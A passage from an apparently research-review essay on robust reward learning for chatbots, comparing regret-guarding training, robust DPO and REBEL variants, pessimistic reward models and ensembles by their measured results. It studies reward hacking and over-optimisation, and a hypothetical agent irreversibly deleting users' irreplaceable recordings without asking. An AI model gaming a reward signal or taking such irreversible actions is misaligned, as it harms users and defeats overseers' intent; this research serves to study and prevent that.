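| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

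An opponent who wants to lower the reward takes 2 points off the answer that the chatbot gives most often. The best defence is to give the top two answers equally often, even though the reward model ranks one above the other. An opponent who wants to raise the regret can add 2 points to a single answer, and the best defence then favours the top answer three to one. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any number of answers, if the reward model ranks them correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong, the policy meant to limit regret earns at least as much true reward as the policy meant to protect reward.

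If π_i is the probability of answer i and r_i is its score, then

highest regret = δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i

Because the budget applies to each prompt separately, the problem splits into small problems like this one if the chatbot can choose its behaviour for each prompt independently. Real chatbots can't quite do this, since the same parameters shape all their answers, and they have far too many possible answers to list. Wang and colleagues therefore sample 16 answers per prompt, add a bonus to those with high scores and low probabilities, and otherwise train as usual. The budget grows as the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour, because the reward model is likely to be less reliable further from that behaviour. The method adds negligible computation.

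They tested the method on a chatbot with half a billion parameters, using a second, larger reward model as a stand-in for people. The two reward models scored the same answer higher in 85.7% of 5,000 pairs. The table gives each method's best improvement over the original chatbot, as measured by the stand-in, and the improvement measured by the training reward model at the same point. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms without this kind of protection.

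| Method | Improvement judged by the stand-in | Improvement judged by the training reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding regret, with a growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Guarding regret, with the bonus on one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Guarding reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Guarding reward produced 38% less improvement than GRPO, while the best version of guarding regret produced 13% more. Implementation details may affect this comparison as well as the choice between reward and regret, because the method that guards reward had a fixed budget and the simpler version of guarding regret did worse than GRPO. Both figures also rely on the stand-in to identify peak performance, and a developer without a stand-in would not know when to stop training.

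The set was not guaranteed to cover the error, because the stand-in's scores could fall outside the budget. But the stand-in influenced the budget. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the budget's starting level from the gap between the two models' scores on a pilot sample, and they tuned other settings with the stand-in's scores. A designer who faces an unknown error has no such scores to guide these choices.

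Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of the training reward model. When it agreed with the stand-in on only 73.6% of pairs, the methods differed more and over-optimisation was worse. At 95.2% agreement, all the methods performed similarly, including the one that guards reward. Protection therefore lowered performance only slightly when the training model was nearly right, and lowered it most when the model was useful but flawed.

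### Changing what people prefer

In a second group of experiments, researchers train a model on one set of preferences and test it on another. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds robust versions of a training method called REBEL. In REBEL, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and the method adjusts the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. The robust versions guard against changes in the training examples. For instance, the version that uses a KL set gives more weight to the examples that the model currently fits worst.

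In one test, Sahu and Wells rewarded GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for text that expressed a mix of 10% anger and 90% fear. They then scored its output on 64 prompts under every mix from all fear to all anger. The scores of ordinary REBEL and of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, fell steadily as the mix moved away from the one used in training. The scores of REBEL with a χ² set fell least. A fixed model's score under a weighted average of two rewards changes linearly with the weights, so a flat line means that the model does about equally well on both emotions. This is valuable only if both scores are high, as Sahu and Wells report for the χ² version.

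The ambiguity set did not cover this shift, because it allowed the mix of examples to change but kept the reward for each example at 10% anger. The protection seems to have worked by making the model less specialised, and it might not help in the same way against a shift in another direction.

Sahu and Wells also trained two larger models on one public collection of prompts and tested them on another, HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of answers that people have compared. A win means that training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary REBEL won on 73.8% of pairs and the robust versions on 76.1% to 77.3%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary REBEL won on 75.0% and the robust versions on 76.9% to 78.0%. The stated uncertainties are between 1 and 1.6 points, so the smaller gains are modest evidence that the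 robust versions do better. This test could not show whether robustness reduces performance on familiar data, because every method faced unfamiliar data.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, measured both sides of the trade. Their method modifies DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It guards against three changes at once: in the proportions of different groups, in the wording of prompts, and in which answer people prefer. For the last of these, the opponent may reverse a fraction ρ of the comparisons. DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers without limit, whereas the robust version aims for a gap of

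ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

This is 4.6 when ρ is 1% and 2.9 when ρ is 5%, so the chatbot is never more certain about a comparison than the assumed error rate allows.

Jian and Yang tested a chatbot with half a billion parameters on ordinary data and on data with all three changes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method got right. Dr.DPO and WDPO are earlier robust versions of DPO. Dr.DPO targets noisy comparisons, and WDPO uses a Wasserstein set around the whole distribution of preferences.

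| Method | Ordinary data: average | Ordinary data: worst group | Changed data: average | Changed data: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.8 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

WDPO's average accuracy is 2.0 points lower than DPO's on ordinary data and 1.6 points higher on changed data. A designer who cared only about average accuracy should therefore choose WDPO only if the chance of such a change were above about 55%. With a second chatbot, which has a billion parameters, WDPO and Dr.DPO had lower average accuracy than DPO in all five test conditions, so the designer would have lost accuracy without gaining any protection.

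On six benchmarks of general ability, TPO lowered no score by more than 1.3 points, and it often improved the score for following instructions. A likely reason is that limiting the chatbot's certainty also keeps it from fitting chance patterns in its training data, which helps even when conditions don't change after training.

However, Jian and Yang tested kinds of error that their ambiguity set covered by construction, though it may not have covered errors as large as those they tested. They changed the proportions of six groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and blended one reward function into another. When they instead reversed training comparisons at random, a method designed for random reversals did best.

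### Protecting the worst-off group

Training for the worst-off group worked less well on its own. Jian and Yang also tested a version of TPO that guarded only against changes in the proportions of groups. Its average accuracy on ordinary data was 2.0 points lower than DPO's. When the proportions did change, it raised the worst group's accuracy only from 76.2% to 76.8%. A version that guarded only against changes in wording raised it to 80.4%, even though the wording had not changed.

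MaxMin-RLHF, a leading method of this kind, learns a separate reward model for each group and then trains the chatbot for the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) find that it performs poorly when that group is a minority. If older households supply 100 of 1,000 comparisons, for example, the typical sampling error of their reward model is about three times what it would be with all 1,000, and the chatbot is then trained on the least reliable model. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns traits that the groups share, so that data from the majority also help the minority. It improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

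Sampling noise also distorts the measurement of worst-group performance. Suppose six groups all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests 100 comparisons from each. The lowest of the six results will average about 75%, so one group will appear disadvantaged when none is. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studies this problem for prompts that tell a language model how to classify text. A researcher who picks the best prompt by its worst-group score takes the lowest of several noisy group scores for each prompt, then the highest of those across prompts. The paper therefore also reports the gain for whichever group was worst before the search. Studies of robust reward learning would benefit from the same check.

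### Pessimistic reward models

A designer can make the reward model itself more cautious instead of changing how the chatbot learns. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly searches for answers the reward model overrates. It samples several answers to a prompt, picks the highest-scoring one, and lowers its score relative to that of an ordinary answer. A second term in the objective penalises the reward model if it stops predicting people's comparisons. The ambiguity set therefore consists, in effect, of reward models that still fit the data well.

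The task was to summarise online posts, and the errors came from a reward model trained on limited data. When the system chose whichever of several summaries the original reward model scored highest, its choices beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time. With the pessimistic reward model, they won 39.2% of the time. With that model, the system could also move far from its original behaviour without a KL penalty and still perform well.

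Xu and colleagues did not construct the error to fall within the set, so whether the set covered it depends on whether some reward model of the chosen type matches people's real preferences. Their proof also requires the training data to cover the policy that the chatbot is compared with. They warn that too much pessimism makes the system reject good answers because they look unfamiliar. The weight on the second term controls how pessimistic the system is, and the designer still has to choose that weight.

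Developers have more often used ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer and the system lowers the combined score when they disagree. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper cited in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), states in its subtitle that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes later experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the comparisons contained errors. It also describes earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the members share, and Gleave and Irving attributed the weak relationship partly to having started every member from the same language model.

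In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble that averaged five reward models reached an improvement of 0.94, and one that also subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models reached 1.00, both well below GRPO's 1.27. But the five models were smaller than the reward model that GRPO used, so these gaps overstate how much the ensemble method itself reduces improvement.

*RewardUQ* (2026) still describes ensembles as the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Alternatives include training one model to predict both a mean and a variance for each answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution and shows that guarding against a KL set turns it back into a single, lower score. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and λ is the price per nat from the KL formula, that score is

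μ − σ²/(2λ)

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble is therefore also a form of robust optimisation, if the disagreement reflects the true uncertainty. Another drawback of ensembles is that developers must train and run several models. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) lists extra computation and excessive caution as the usual limitations of robust training methods.

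### Earlier methods for robots and imitation

The idea of planning cautiously under an uncertain reward function is older than these chatbots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain its central assumption, which is that designers adjust a reward function until it works well in the places where they test it. In the notation of this model, w is the true list of weights on the features of an outcome, and w′ is the list that the designer writes down:

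P(designer writes w′ | truth is w) ∝ exp(w · F(w′))

F(w′) gives the feature totals of a robot that optimises w′ in the test environment. If the test rooms contain no glass ornaments, the total for broken glass is always zero, so the designer's choice of w′ provides no evidence about how bad broken glass is. The robot remains as uncertain about this as it was under the prior. A risk-averse robot would then keep away from ornaments in a new house, while a robot that took w′ literally might ignore them.

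Krasheninnikov and colleagues extended the method to two reward functions that conflict. They tested seven ways of combining the functions in a simulated kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, but could not reverse any step. One reward function gave 3 for cake and nothing for toast, the other did the opposite, and both gave 1 for pasta. If either function might be wrong about any food, both high scores could be mistakes and the person might want only pasta, so the agent should leave the flour alone. If at least one function is right about what to make, the agent should start the dough, which both cake and toast require. No method could do both, and the better choice depended on an assumption about the error that the agent could not check.

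The methods that left the flour alone did so because the researchers had required them to include the reward function that favours pasta. This guaranteed that the set of reward functions covered the error, but the agent made nothing. In another test, both reward functions favoured cake. Six methods made it, but the seventh allowed for so much error that cake might have been harmful, and did not make it.

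A 2020 method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning, let designers choose how much performance to give up. It maximises a weighted sum of expected return and CVaR over the posterior on reward functions. In the folder example, an agent that applied such a sum to the regrets, with CVaR at 10%, would ask before deleting unless the weight on the average were above about 97%. Chatbot designers now face similar choices when they set the penalty on an ensemble's disagreement or the weight that Xu and colleagues put on fitting the data. None of these methods includes a way to determine the right setting.

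### Rare losses and values that nobody listed

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the error themselves, so they knew what to test. Wang and colleagues did not choose theirs by hand, but they defined it as the difference between two reward models. Their stand-in for people also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to improve the training reward model. If the stand-in's scores don't account for something that people care about, a chatbot can destroy it without losing any points. Tests of this kind cannot reveal a value hypothesis that is missing from both training and evaluation.

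Hypotheses that researchers have listed can also be too rare to appear in a test. The emotion test had 64 prompts, and Wang and colleagues used 512 test prompts. If one household in a thousand has irreplaceable recordings, a random sample of 64 households has a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 512 has a 40% chance.

This makes protection look less worthwhile than it is. Ordinary samples measure the losses that protection causes well, because cases where caution is unnecessary are common, but they usually miss the rare losses that it prevents. From a typical sample of 64 households, none of which has any recordings, a researcher would conclude that asking is more than four times as harmful as deleting at once, just as a designer who never thought of hypothesis C would. The researcher would need some 25,000 households to estimate the average regret of deleting to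 within about 0.1.

A larger sample would not help if the score does not reflect the size of a loss. In a win rate, losing a family's only recordings counts as one lost comparison, the same as writing an awkward sentence. A method that protected every household with recordings would raise the win rate by at most 0.1 points, less than a tenth of the smallest uncertainty in Sahu and Wells's results.

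*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the risk that optimisation will lead a chatbot to answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. Researchers therefore need to test the trained system itself, as Wang and colleagues did, and repeat the test after further training.

Researchers can also create rare cases on purpose, for example by building a thousand folders that contain irreplaceable recordings and counting how often the agent deletes one without asking. This would measure the agent's regret under hypothesis C directly, without a sample of a million households. It would not show how common such households are, which an averaging agent needs to know. Researchers would also have to think of hypothesis C before they could build the test.
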